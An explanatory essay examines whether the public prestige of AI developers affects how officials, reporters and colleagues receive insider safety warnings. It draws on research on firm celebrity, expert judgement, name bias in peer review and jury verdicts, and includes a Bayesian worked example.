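# Does the public prestige of AI developers shape how safety warnings are received?

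## What prestige means and how AI developers came to have it

AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the people who lead those companies. Since 2020, some of their employees have warned that these companies take serious risks with safety. Over roughly the same period, the companies and their leaders have won scientific prizes, appeared on magazine covers and received invitations from governments. The question is whether that prestige changes how much weight people give the warnings.

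Suppose an engineer resigns from a celebrated AI company and says that it cut short the safety tests on its newest model. An official at a regulator can open an inquiry or set the complaint aside. A reporter can investigate, or print the company's denial and drop the story. A colleague who still works there can back the engineer, or conclude that the engineer knew only some of the facts. None of them can easily rerun the tests, but they all know the company's name and have probably seen its chief executive on a magazine cover. Would they decide differently if the same complaint concerned an unknown firm?

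### The terms

Prestige means esteem in the eyes of an audience. Researchers who study organisations distinguish several kinds. Status is a person's or firm's place in a ranking of general social standing. Rindova, Pollock and Hayward (2006), in *Celebrity Firms*, trace it largely to affiliations, because outsiders infer that a firm is good when prominent partners are willing to deal with it. Reputation is what an audience believes about a specific quality on the basis of past conduct, so a company can have an excellent reputation for its products and a poor one for care with safety. Celebrity combines wide public attention with positive feeling, so a firm that is merely notorious does not have it.

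The distinctions matter because firms with a lot of one kind of prestige behave differently from firms with a lot of another. In *A Tale of Two Assets* (2010), firms with a strong reputation were less likely than others to announce results that beat expectations, while celebrity firms were more likely to. *Safe Bets or Hot Hands?* also treats status and celebrity as separate assets in its study of internet companies that went public between 1995 and 2000. Because these assets are separate, a Nobel Prize that raises an AI laboratory's status is weak evidence of whether the laboratory tests its products properly.

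An insider warning is a claim by a current or former employee or director that the organisation's conduct or product is unsafe. This excludes much of what AI executives say. A chief executive who predicts that AI in general will destroy jobs or endanger humanity is warning about a technology, and usually vouching for the company at the same time, whereas the engineer in the example is accusing the company. Reception is how an audience responds to an insider warning, which may include ignoring, reporting, believing, investigating or acting on it. One response can occur without another, as when newspapers cover a warning for a week but no official investigates it.

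### Four possible answers

One possibility is that prestige protects the developer. Officials, reporters and colleagues who think well of the company would give it the benefit of the doubt while the facts are uncertain, a tendency researchers call the halo effect. If so, people should be less likely to believe or investigate an accusation against an admired company than the same accusation against an obscure one.

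A developer's prestige could also work against it, by lending weight to criticism from former employees. An engineer who leaves a famous laboratory keeps its name as a credential, which strengthens the engineer's accusations against the company. An audience's esteem for the company and its esteem for the critic therefore need separate treatment, even where one is the source of the other.

Reporters and officials watch famous companies more closely than obscure ones, and a company that has advertised its care with safety gives critics a standard to hold it to. Audiences may also punish an admired company more harshly once its fault is established, an effect known as the halo tax.

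Prestige may matter much less than other causes. A warning's effect could depend mostly on whether the engineer giving it has documents, whether any law covers the conduct, which party holds power and what else is in the news that week. This possibility is hard to rule out because prestigious developers also tend to be rich and well connected. An official might go easy on such a company out of admiration, fear of its lawyers, or both.

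More than one of these answers could be true, for different audiences or at different stages. A reporter might cover the engineer's story because the company is famous, and an official might set it aside for the same reason. The warning would then get heavy coverage but no action. The same thing could happen if prestige drew the coverage but something else, such as the absence of a law, prevented action.

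### How celebrity is made

Of the kinds of prestige, celebrity has the origins that researchers can trace most directly, because it comes mainly from news coverage. Rindova and colleagues argue that business reporters must supply something unexpected on a regular schedule, so they look for change and tell it as a drama to hold their readers. They present a shift in an industry as a conflict that upsets a settled situation. They make one firm the protagonist and credit it with results that many firms and outside forces brought about. They also describe the firm's culture and leaders in ways that give it a personality readers can like or identify with.

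Their examples come mostly from an earlier technology boom. Journalists portrayed Yahoo! as the first search company to go public, although its rivals Excite and Lycos had done so before it. A 1997 profile recounted how a Yahoo! producer had the company's logo tattooed on his buttocks to keep a promise about the share price. Every fact in such a story may be accurate, but the reporter can still distort the picture by stressing some facts and playing down others. Firms encourage such coverage by breaking industry norms and managing the impressions they give.

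*Celebrity Firms*, by Rindova and colleagues, opens with a passage from 2000 that likens the energy company Enron to a young Elvis Presley crashing through the skylight at a country-club dance. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year. The case shows that a firm can become a celebrity while engaged in serious misconduct, though one example cannot show how often this happens. The paper is theoretical and leaves its propositions for others to test.

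Lovelace, Bundy and colleagues did collect evidence, on chief executives, for *The Push and Pull of Attaining CEO Celebrity* (2022). They argue that journalists "pull" into the spotlight executives who are demographically unusual for the role, such as women or people who are not white, or whose companies depart from what the rest of the industry does. Other executives "push" themselves forward by being available and supplying plenty of quotes, as Timothy Pollock, a co-author of both studies, explained to Butcher in *Two Factors That Make Some CEOs Celebrities*. The data supported both mechanisms. Self-promotion helped, but executives also needed something distinctive about them to reach the top tier of celebrity. Lovelace and colleagues describe the association between performance and celebrity as modest at best, so fame is a poor guide for officials judging an executive's competence.

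Coverage of AI fits this pattern closely. The cover story *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year* (Campbell, 2025) credits a small group of people with having driven the economy and shaped geopolitics. It opens by presenting Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as a protagonist with a character, standing silent and exhausted over a studio table before someone puts on an Aerosmith song.

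Anthropic took a nonconforming action in early 2026, when it infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards that keep its technology out of mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons (Axios, 2026). A company that defies the government is a natural main character for a news story. The same reporting routine could also work against a developer. An engineer who resigns in protest also gives reporters a conflict to cover, and they have less to explain when the company is familiar.

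### Prizes, lists and covers

The modern run of honours for AI developers began soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In September 2023 TIME published its first list of influential people in AI, *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023*. Such a list can spread prestige further, to institutions connected with the people on it. Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023) celebrated the university's ties to six of them, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Sam Jacobs, TIME's editor-in-chief, called the group "a map of the relationships and power centers" behind AI, which describes their influence without judging their conduct.

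The Nobel Prizes of October 2024 brought more prestige. Geoffrey Hinton shared the physics prize with John Hopfield for work that underlies machine learning with neural networks. A day later, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind won half of the chemistry prize for predicting the structures of proteins with AI; the other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins. Only Hassabis and Jumper worked for a developer at the time. Hinton had left Google in 2023 and spoke freely about the dangers of AI, so his prize raised the standing of both the field and one of its critics.

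TIME's honours continued through 2025. According to a TIME press release (2025), the magazine's staff spent months researching that year's AI list and asked industry leaders and dozens of expert sources for recommendations. People in the industry therefore had some say in who was honoured. In December the magazine named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. One of the covers pictured eight technology leaders, including Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The headline of Catalini (2025), *Time names ‘Architects of AI’ as its 2025 Person of the Year*, quoted TIME's phrase about AI's "full potential" having "roared into view". In its own citation, the magazine was more guarded and praised the group "for wowing and worrying humanity". Schumacher (2025), in *Time names 'Architects of AI' person of the year*, pointed out that the title does not always go to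 a force for good.

In 2026 Amodei made TIME's general list of the hundred most influential people for the second time (The Free Press Journal, *Top tech leaders that made it to TIME's 100 most influential people*, 2026). Sundar Pichai of Google and Sarah Friar of OpenAI were also on it. TIME's fourth AI list, published in August, included Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, as well as labour advocates and an actor who campaigns for artists' rights (The Express Tribune, *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026*, 2026). Jacobs now described the field as "explosive and divisive".

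These honours are a limited measure of prestige. Apart from the Nobel Prizes, they all come from one magazine, whose choices do not follow achievement very closely. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (2026) noted that the August list left out the heads of two leading AI chip companies but included Paris Hilton. The lists show reasonably well when AI developers became celebrities, but they are weaker evidence of how regulators or engineers rank the same companies.

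### What the public thinks

AI is unpopular with US voters, despite the magazine covers. NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters, between February 27 and March 3, how they felt about a series of people, groups and terms. For AI, 26% were positive, 46% negative and 27% neutral. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reported that this made AI less popular than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. More voters were positive about ICE (38%), but more were also negative about it (56%), and the net scores (minus 20 for AI, minus 18 for ICE) are too close for a poll of this size to establish which is less popular. Fewer voters felt very negative about AI (22%) than about ICE (47%).

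Other survey results are similar. In the same NBC News poll, 57% of voters thought that AI's downsides outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought the reverse (The Washington Times, 2026). Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. By October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll (Bull, 2026).

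Opinion of a technology is separate from opinion of the people who build it, and fewer surveys have asked about those people by name. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) and two companion pages, *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026), report on a survey of 2,000 US adults from April 21 to 23, 2026. In August, CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that most respondents distrusted all nine executives on the list. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. TechSpot gave the figures for several of the others.

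| Executive | Favourable, all adults (Verasight) | Unfavourable, all adults | Not familiar, all adults | Trust on AI, ages 18–34 (TechSpot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 18% | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 12% | 13% | 50% | 24% |
| Elon Musk (SpaceX) | 34% | 47% | 2% | 30% |

The trust figures probably overstate distrust. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) led with Amodei's result and presented it as a sign of a growing backlash. But the 31% who trusted Altman and the 69% who distrusted him add up to 100%, which leaves no room for people with no opinion. If half of all adults did not know who Amodei was in April, some of the young people who didn't express trust in him in August had most likely never heard of him.

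Amodei's case also shows how far prestige depends on the audience. He has appeared twice on TIME's general list and once on its most prominent cover of the year, but half of the country doesn't know who he is, so he hardly qualifies as a celebrity with the general public. Musk has nearly universal attention, but only a third of adults feel positively about him. *Celebrity Firms* uses the word infamy for attention combined with negative feeling. *Celebrity and Infamy* (2017) adds that an organisation can be a celebrity to some groups and infamous to others, depending on whether its identity fits theirs. It also argues that celebrity is easier to lose than infamy.

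A company's prestige seems to depend partly on the political identity of its audience. In May 2026 the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in America, put Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th. Axios reported that OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a gap of 1 point in 2024. Anthropic's gap was 1 point, even after its quarrel with a Republican administration. These scores are closer to a measure of overall esteem than of beliefs about safety. Still, they show that the public can think highly of a company while the government is furious with it, and that a company and its chief executive can have quite different reputations.

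### Why honours and doubts coexist

The honours and the polls differ partly because different people are answering different questions. TIME's editors, with advice from the industry, decide who has influence, and the Nobel committees decide who made a great discovery. Pollsters ask the public whether it likes AI or trusts someone to handle it responsibly. Someone can consistently believe that Hassabis deserved a Nobel Prize, that Altman is among the most influential people alive, and that neither fact is a reason to trust their companies with something dangerous. Mixed feelings about the technology make this easier. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans are optimistic about AI's scientific advances but worried about jobs, and want to slow its development without stopping it.

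The developers have also added to the doubts themselves. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has predicted the automation of most office tasks within 18 months. In *AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’ talking about AI*, Angelo (2026) connects such statements to both the rise in the companies' valuations and the backlash. By April 2026 the backlash had turned violent. A man allegedly threw a firebomb at the gate of Altman's home, and some social media commenters cheered. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called some of the public talk about AI irresponsible and urged the industry to do more to explain the benefits.

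In the opening example, the official, the reporter and the colleague decide what happens to the engineer's complaint, and none of these polls sampled people like them. The engineer may therefore gain little from the fact that much of the public is already inclined to believe the worst of the industry. A colleague who turned down other jobs to work at a famous laboratory probably thinks better of it than the average voter does. Officials' views are harder to predict, because some will admire the developers whose leaders they meet and others will answer to politicians who have read the same polls.

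## How people judge experts whose claims they cannot check

Both sides in the engineer's dispute with the company know more about the safety tests than the official who has to judge between them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. He asks whether laypeople can have good reasons to trust one expert over a rival without becoming experts themselves.

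Much of what experts assert is "esoteric", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether it is true. The official cannot tell, for example, whether the tests covered the model's most dangerous abilities. Other statements are "exoteric", meaning that anyone can check them. The official can find out whether the engineer worked on the testing team and, with the right documents, whether the tests took five days or the planned six weeks. Goldman compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime but can learn which witness was there and how well each one sees. An engineer who reports a skipped test is partly a witness of this kind and does not need to be eminent to be credible.

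Goldman also distinguishes expertise from a reputation for it. An expert holds a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. A "reputational expert" is someone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. Prestige creates reputational experts, and the official needs to know whether they are also experts on the matter in dispute.

### Five kinds of evidence

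Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use to choose between two rival experts: their arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, agreement from other experts, and appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge them. Prestige is a plausible substitute for only some of these.

A layperson who cannot assess the premises can still notice that one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman accepts this as a modest sign of superior expertise. Quick and fluent answers are a weaker sign, because people can be coached to give them. Even the modest sign could mislead in the engineer's case, because a company has lawyers and a press office to prepare its replies, while a former employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement may have to leave an objection unanswered.

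Prestige also reveals little about interests. Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The AI company has an obvious financial interest in its tests being judged adequate, however many prizes its scientists have won. The engineer may have an interest too, such as a grievance or a job with a competitor. An outsider can often discover such facts, so they are some of the most useful evidence the official has.

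Prestige fits best in the category of appraisals by qualified people. Degrees, professional accreditation and prizes all record the judgement of people who understood the work. A Nobel Prize is one such appraisal, but only of the discovery it honours, not of the winner's safety testing.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may later become one that anyone can check. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't. AI developers have this kind of track record for technical success, since anyone can try their products and see that they work, but their record on safety is much harder to see. If a company skips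 a test and nothing goes wrong, outsiders learn nothing, and they may never hear of a failure that the company fixed quietly. The public can therefore verify the achievements that make a developer famous far more easily than the lack of care that the engineer alleges.

### When agreement adds nothing

Agreement from other experts looks like strong evidence, and a famous company can usually produce plenty of it. Goldman uses probability theory to show when it is worthless. Let H be the claim that the tests were adequate, X the event that the company's head of safety endorses H, and Y the event that a colleague endorses it as well. The two endorsements together support H in proportion to this likelihood ratio:

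[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]

The left-hand bracket is the support from the head of safety alone, and the right-hand bracket is what the colleague adds. Suppose the colleague would side with the head of safety 80% of the time whether or not the tests were adequate. The right-hand bracket is then 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, so the colleague's endorsement gives the official no further reason to believe H, and neither would endorsements from a hundred such colleagues. Goldman calls a person like this a non-discriminating reflector. To count as extra evidence, the colleague must be more likely to endorse H when it is true than when it is false, for instance because the colleague ran some of the tests or looked for flaws in the results.

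The same reasoning applies to the company's critics. A second former employee adds considerably to the evidence if the two saw different tests cut short, but five who repeat one person's story provide no more evidence than that person alone.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers could be informative, for example, if they choose carefully whom to follow, because their choice is then evidence about the leader. Talented engineers who compete to work at a laboratory reveal something about it, but they reveal something about its safety testing only if they looked into that before they joined, rather than being attracted by its research, pay and fame.

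### Credit, boundaries and kinds of expertise

Goldman is concerned with what laypeople ought to believe, while sociologists of science have studied whom people actually believe. Robert K. Merton gave the best-known account in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). He argued that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, and named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. The effect also applies to attention, because contributions are more visible when they come from eminent scientists than from unknown ones.

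A company and its former employee contradict each other rather than making comparable contributions to a shared body of knowledge, so giving the company's account more credit means giving the employee's less. Unequal attention could do as much damage as unequal belief, because officials and reporters may read a famous laboratory's safety report closely and never open the employee's reply.

The sides may also disagree about who is entitled to an opinion. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) uses the term boundary-work for scientists' efforts to present their own activity as science and a rival's as something else, to win authority and resources or protect their independence. One of its cases is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practical and rested on observation when he contrasted it with religion, but that it was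 theoretical and pursued knowledge for its own sake when he contrasted it with the work of engineers and mechanics.

An AI company can likewise describe safety testing as a rigorous discipline when it reassures a regulator, and as a young science full of open questions when a critic asks why it skipped a test. It can call the engineer an activist, or a specialist who lacked the full context. The engineer can also do boundary-work by calling the company's safety report marketing. Prestige gives the company an advantage because audiences already regard a laboratory with Nobel laureates as a place where science happens.

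*The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002), offers a way of judging such claims on their merits. It distinguishes "contributory expertise", which is knowing enough to do the work of a field, from "interactional expertise", which is knowing enough to discuss the work intelligently with those who do it, but not enough to do it. Neither depends on formal credentials. In an example the paper takes from the sociologist Brian Wynne, fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated the land of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how the hills differed, which mattered for managing the contamination, but government scientists largely ignored them.

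On this view, the official should ask what each person in the dispute has done. An engineer who ran the tests has contributory expertise in them. A policy adviser or a director who resigns in protest may have only interactional expertise about the tests, though they could know first-hand what the board heard about them. A chief executive with a Nobel Prize has contributory expertise in the work that won it, but may know less about these tests than a junior member of the testing team. Officials who defer to the most eminent person in the room can easily miss these differences.

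### What happens when evaluators see a famous name

Several research teams have measured how much a name or an honour changes people's judgement of work. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports the cleanest experiment, which used a finance paper by two members of the research team. One was Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar. The other was Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, who had 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and the team randomly varied whether they saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. Smith and Inoua had kept the paper offline so that reviewers could not look it up.

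Some reviewers saw a name in the invitation, which could have affected who agreed to take part. The main comparison therefore uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation named nobody. They saw a name, if at all, only on the manuscript. Rounded to whole percentages, their recommendations were:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
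| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua (early-career researcher) | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. They did so even though they had the paper in front of them and the training to check it. An official who is less able to check a claim has more reason to rely on the name of the person making it.

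The evidence that Smith's name helped the paper is stronger than the evidence that Inoua's name hurt it. Reviewers who accepted after the invitation named Inoua as the author were milder than the rest, and among them the disadvantage relative to an anonymous paper was no longer statistically significant. Smith's advantage held up under the same check. The experiment used one paper and one pair of authors, so the size of the gap may not carry over even to other papers. The reviewers also heard from only one side, whereas an official judging a safety dispute has a rival account that could draw attention to weaknesses in the famous party's case.

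Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, studied evaluators who did not know they were being tested. They modeled the study on Merton's anecdote about the physicist Lord Rayleigh. A committee rejected one of Rayleigh's manuscripts as the work of a crank when his name had accidentally been left off, then found merit in it after learning who wrote it. Simcoe and Waguespack found the same kind of accident on a large scale at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary body that develops technical standards for the internet. The task force announced each new proposal by email, and between 2000 and 2003 its clerical staff often replaced some of the authors' names with "et al." when they were busy.

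The researchers counted authors as high in status if they had ever chaired one of the body's working groups. Among 3,719 unsolicited proposals from individuals, those with a chair's name in the announcement were about 10 percentage points more likely to reach publication than those with no chair among their authors. When "et al." hid the chair's name, that advantage shrank by 6.6 points, or about two-thirds, after adjusting for the effect of "et al." on proposals from other authors. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), gives an estimate of up to three-quarters. These are large effects, given that anyone who opened a proposal could read the full list of authors on its front page.

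Attention seems to explain much of this. Proposals that visibly named a chair came up on more of the body's email lists, which gave their authors more chances to improve them. Hiding a chair's name made no difference among the 1,326 proposals from the working groups themselves, many of which were in effect commissioned. By analogy, the name on a warning would matter much more if it arrived unprompted in a crowded inbox than if an official had asked for it. This extrapolates from engineers reading technical proposals, but it suggests that an inquiry could reduce the disadvantage of being unknown by calling insiders to testify.

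It is also hard to separate status from reputation in this study. When Simcoe and Waguespack controlled for how many standards documents an author had already published, hiding that record still lowered the odds of publication, but hiding a chair's name no longer had a measurable effect. Readers may have been responding to a relevant track record, as Goldman would advise.

An honour can also change how people see work that already exists. Merton pointed out that the French Academy has only 40 seats, so whoever would have been the 41st member is about as good as the 40th but much less celebrated. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, looked for the effect of such an honour on scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious American funder of biomedical research. The appointment also brings money, so they counted citations only to papers published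 before it, which the money could not have improved. They paired 3,636 of these papers with papers by winners of early-career prizes, matching them on journal, year, number of authors and citations up to the appointment.

The effect was small. Papers published two years before the appointment showed no visible gain in citations, nor did older papers as a group. Papers published the year before it gained 24 extra citations over ten years, while the matched papers averaged 68 citations. This gain would lift a typical paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. It was larger where quality was harder to judge, as with papers in less prestigious journals, on newer topics, or drawing on several fields. It was also larger for scientists who were less eminent before the appointment.

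These patterns have conflicting implications for AI. A warning about a new model is recent, hard to assess and often spans several fields, so prestige should affect its reception more than that of a paper in a well-known journal. However, companies that are already famous may gain little from one more prize or magazine cover. Scientific fame can also have a larger effect than the small average suggests. In finance and economics, where authors are usually listed alphabetically, Engelberg, Eswar and Van Wesep (2024) found that papers with a famous first author had many more citations than papers with a famous second or third author, even though name order was unrelated to quality.

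Citations have no correct value, so none of this work can establish how much credit a paper deserved. In baseball, an umpire's calls can be checked against a correct answer. When a batter does not swing, the umpire judges whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box over home plate. If it did, he calls a strike, which favours the pitcher; otherwise he calls a ball. Cameras in every major-league park record where the pitch went. Kim and King (2014), in *Seeing Stars*, compared umpires' calls with the camera data for 756,848 pitches from 2008 and 2009. They measured a pitcher's status by how many times he had been selected for the All-Star Game, an annual honour that depends on the votes of fans, players and managers.

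Umpires mistakenly called a strike on 12.8% of balls from pitchers with no All-Star selections and 14.9% from pitchers with five. They mistakenly called a ball on 18.9% of strikes from the first group and 17.2% from the second. Status therefore helped pitchers with both kinds of mistake, even though the umpires were professionals who knew the league was monitoring their accuracy. The differences are only about two percentage points, much smaller than the gap in the peer-review experiment. Umpires see the pitch themselves and decide instantly, whereas officials usually depend on other people's accounts and have months to think.

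Among pitchers known for precise control, umpires called more undeserved strikes for those with high status, but status made no detectable difference for pitchers known to be wild. If officials behave similarly in the engineer's case, fame would protect an AI company best when they also believe it is careful, and a company with a poor safety record would gain little from its scientists' prizes.

All of these evaluators were judging the quality of work, not accusations. Jury verdicts and experiments that vary who delivers a message are closer to judging an accusation.

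### A worked example

Relying on prestige can be reasonable and is not always a bias. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows when it is reasonable. Suppose that 5% of admired AI firms and 20% of ordinary ones have a serious safety failing. An employee issues a warning at 60% of the firms with a failing and, by mistake or out of malice, at 10% of the firms without one. A warning is therefore six times as likely at a firm with a failing as at one without.

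In a hypothetical group of 1,000 admired firms, 50 have a failing. Thirty of those produce a warning, as do 95 of the 950 sound firms. Only 30 of the 125 warnings, or 24%, are correct. In a group of 1,000 ordinary firms, 200 have a failing. Of those, 120 produce a warning, as do 80 of the 800 sound firms, so 120 of the 200 warnings, or 60%, are correct. An official who investigates only when a warning has more than a 30% chance of being correct will investigate the ordinary firm and set aside an identical warning about the admired one.

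If admired firms really do have fewer failings, the official has made no error. Some correct warnings go uninvestigated, but any threshold above zero has that effect. Now suppose that people admire these firms only for their technical success, and that 20% of them have serious failings, the same share as other firms. The official still puts the chance that a warning is correct at 24%, when it is actually 60%. Out of 1,000 admired firms, the official would dismiss 200 warnings, 120 of them correct. The official reasons the same way in both cases, and the only difference is whether admired firms are actually safer.

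A 30% cutoff makes sense if missing a failing is a little over twice as bad as opening a needless inquiry. If it is ten times as bad, the cutoff should be about 9%, and the official should investigate both firms. Prestige changes the decision only when the cutoff falls between the two probabilities, so it should matter least for warnings with the gravest possible consequences, provided officials take those consequences into account.

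To check whether reviewers relied too heavily on names, Simcoe and Waguespack borrowed a test from the economics of discrimination. If reviewers are too lenient with a favoured group, the work they accept from that group should turn out worse. Simcoe and Waguespack found no clear sign of this in how often patents and academic articles cited the published standards, and tentatively concluded that readers were using names as a fair guide to quality. For warnings, the prediction is reversed. If officials demand too much evidence before they investigate admired firms, the complaints they do pursue against those firms should prove correct more often than those they pursue against other firms. The test is reliable only for borderline cases, which are hard to identify, and a difference in the overall rate could have other causes.

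So far the official has trusted the engineer equally in both cases. Suppose instead that the official considers the engineer bitter or poorly informed, and thinks such a person would issue a warning at 30% of sound firms rather than 10%. A warning is then only twice as likely at a firm with a failing as at a sound one.

| Firm | Before the warning | After it, ratio of six | After it, ratio of two |
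|---|---|---|---|
| Admired | 5% | 24% | 9.5% |
| Ordinary | 20% | 60% | 33% |

The official would still investigate the ordinary firm, but only just. The warning about the admired firm has lost most of its force. A prestigious company can therefore benefit twice, because the official expects fewer failings there and may also take the company's word that the engineer is unreliable.

Prestige could also raise the ratio, because an engineer who accuses a famous employer may lose a lot of pay and future prospects, and so is less likely to do it on a whim. If only 5% of sound admired firms produced a warning, the ratio would be twelve, and the probability of a failing would rise to 39%. That is high enough for the official to open an inquiry, even though the official started out believing that only one admired firm in twenty has a serious failing.

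## What fame does for companies and executives accused of wrongdoing

Jurors in an employment lawsuit have much the same task as the official in the engineer's case. An employee accuses the company of wrongdoing, the company denies it, and people who were not there have to decide whom to believe. McDonnell and King (2018), in *Order in the Court*, used such lawsuits to test whether a company's prestige affects the outcome. They found that juries were less likely to find prestigious companies at fault, but punished them more heavily when they did.

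### Why prestige could both protect and harm

Their explanation starts with the juror who admires a company and so expects it to behave well. People tend to interpret evidence in ways that confirm what they already believe. McDonnell and King cite an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which women read a study claiming that coffee was harmful to women's health. Heavy coffee drinkers found the study less convincing than women who didn't drink coffee. In the same way, the halo effect may lead a juror who thinks well of a company to see an innocent reason for a dismissal that would look suspicious at another firm.

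Once the jury has decided that the company broke the law, jurors can no longer easily interpret its conduct as innocent. Their high expectations now make the conduct look worse, because the company has let down people who trusted it. This effect is called the halo tax. McDonnell and King draw on work by Koehler and Gershoff, who found that people recommend harsher punishment for a person or organisation that has violated their trust.

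Fragale and colleagues found that observers think high-status wrongdoers acted more deliberately, which may also explain why they are punished more severely. Whether betrayal or perceived intent causes this halo tax matters for AI developers, because much of the public already distrusts them. People cannot feel betrayed by a company they never trusted, so a distrusted developer might escape most of the tax if betrayal is the cause. It would not escape if people punish prestigious companies because they assume those companies acted deliberately.

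### The evidence from jury trials

American discrimination lawsuits are convenient for testing this account because the jury first decides whether the company is liable, and only then considers what it should pay. Compensatory damages cover the employee's losses, and the evidence largely determines the amount. Punitive damages are meant only to punish the company, and juries have much more discretion over them, so McDonnell and King used them to measure how severely juries punished companies.

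McDonnell and King started with 826 large US companies that *Fortune* magazine surveyed for its Most Admired rankings between 1998 and 2008. Executives, directors and analysts score companies from 0 to 10 for these rankings, and the researchers treated the score as a measure of status. They measured each company's reputation as an employer separately, by its position on *Fortune*'s list of the best companies to work for. They then searched a legal database and found 791 discrimination cases against these companies. Of these, 131 settled and judges dismissed 104. Juries decided the other 556 and found the company liable in 297.

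McDonnell and King adjusted for company size and profitability, the number of plaintiffs, the type of discrimination, and differences between states, years and industries. Companies one standard deviation above the mean in status had about a 10% lower probability of being found liable than companies one standard deviation below it. Among companies that lost, predicted punitive damages were about $3.1 million for the high-status group and $1.3 million for the low-status group.

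A reputation as a good employer gave no detectable protection at the first stage, although it is much more relevant to a charge of discrimination than general prestige. At the second stage, predicted punitive damages were $3.6 million for companies with a strong reputation as employers and $1.3 million for those with a weak one. McDonnell and King suggest that jurors know which companies are generally admired but have rarely heard how they rank as employers. The employee's lawyer may then bring up the ranking when arguing for a larger award.

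If this is correct, jurors gave weight to general fame and ignored the more relevant record, the opposite of what Goldman would recommend. Baseball umpires did better. Among pitchers known for poor control, they showed no detectable favour to the stars. But umpires see the same pitchers repeatedly and know their records. Officials who deal with AI companies could resemble either group, depending on how much they know about each company's past conduct. A developer's published safety promises might also work like the employer ranking, doing little to discredit an accusation but giving critics a strong argument for punishment once someone proves it.

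The direction of these effects is better established than their size. Kellogg Insight's *Juries Treat Prestigious Companies Differently in Employment Discrimination Suits* (2018), which includes interviews with both researchers, describes 519 verdicts, 238 of them against the company. It reports a 14% reduction in the chance of liability and describes a different measure of reputation as an employer, but the overall pattern is the same. The dollar figures are especially uncertain because the largest award in the sample was about $80 million, while the average was only $1.28 million. The predictions for high-status and low-status firms are both above that average.

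If these figures are taken at face value, prestige costs companies more in punitive damages than it saves them. If juries found against low-status companies in 58 of 100 trials and against high-status companies in 48 of 100, the low-status companies would pay about $75 million in total at the predicted amounts, and the high-status companies about $149 million. Because each loss costs high-status companies about 2.4 times as much, they would pay less overall only if their chance of an adverse verdict were more than 58% lower than that of low-status companies.

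That calculation assumes that every case reaches a verdict. A jury has to decide, but an official who receives the engineer's complaint can ignore it. If prestige makes an inquiry much less likely to begin, the developer could keep benefiting from the halo effect without ever facing the halo tax.

### What the verdicts leave open

Nobody knows which of the 556 companies had actually discriminated. Admired companies might win more often because they treat employees better, in which case jurors are right to trust them. But McDonnell and King cite Mishina and colleagues (2010), who found that prominent, high-status manufacturers were more likely than their peers to break the law, although that finding is based only on offences that authorities detected.

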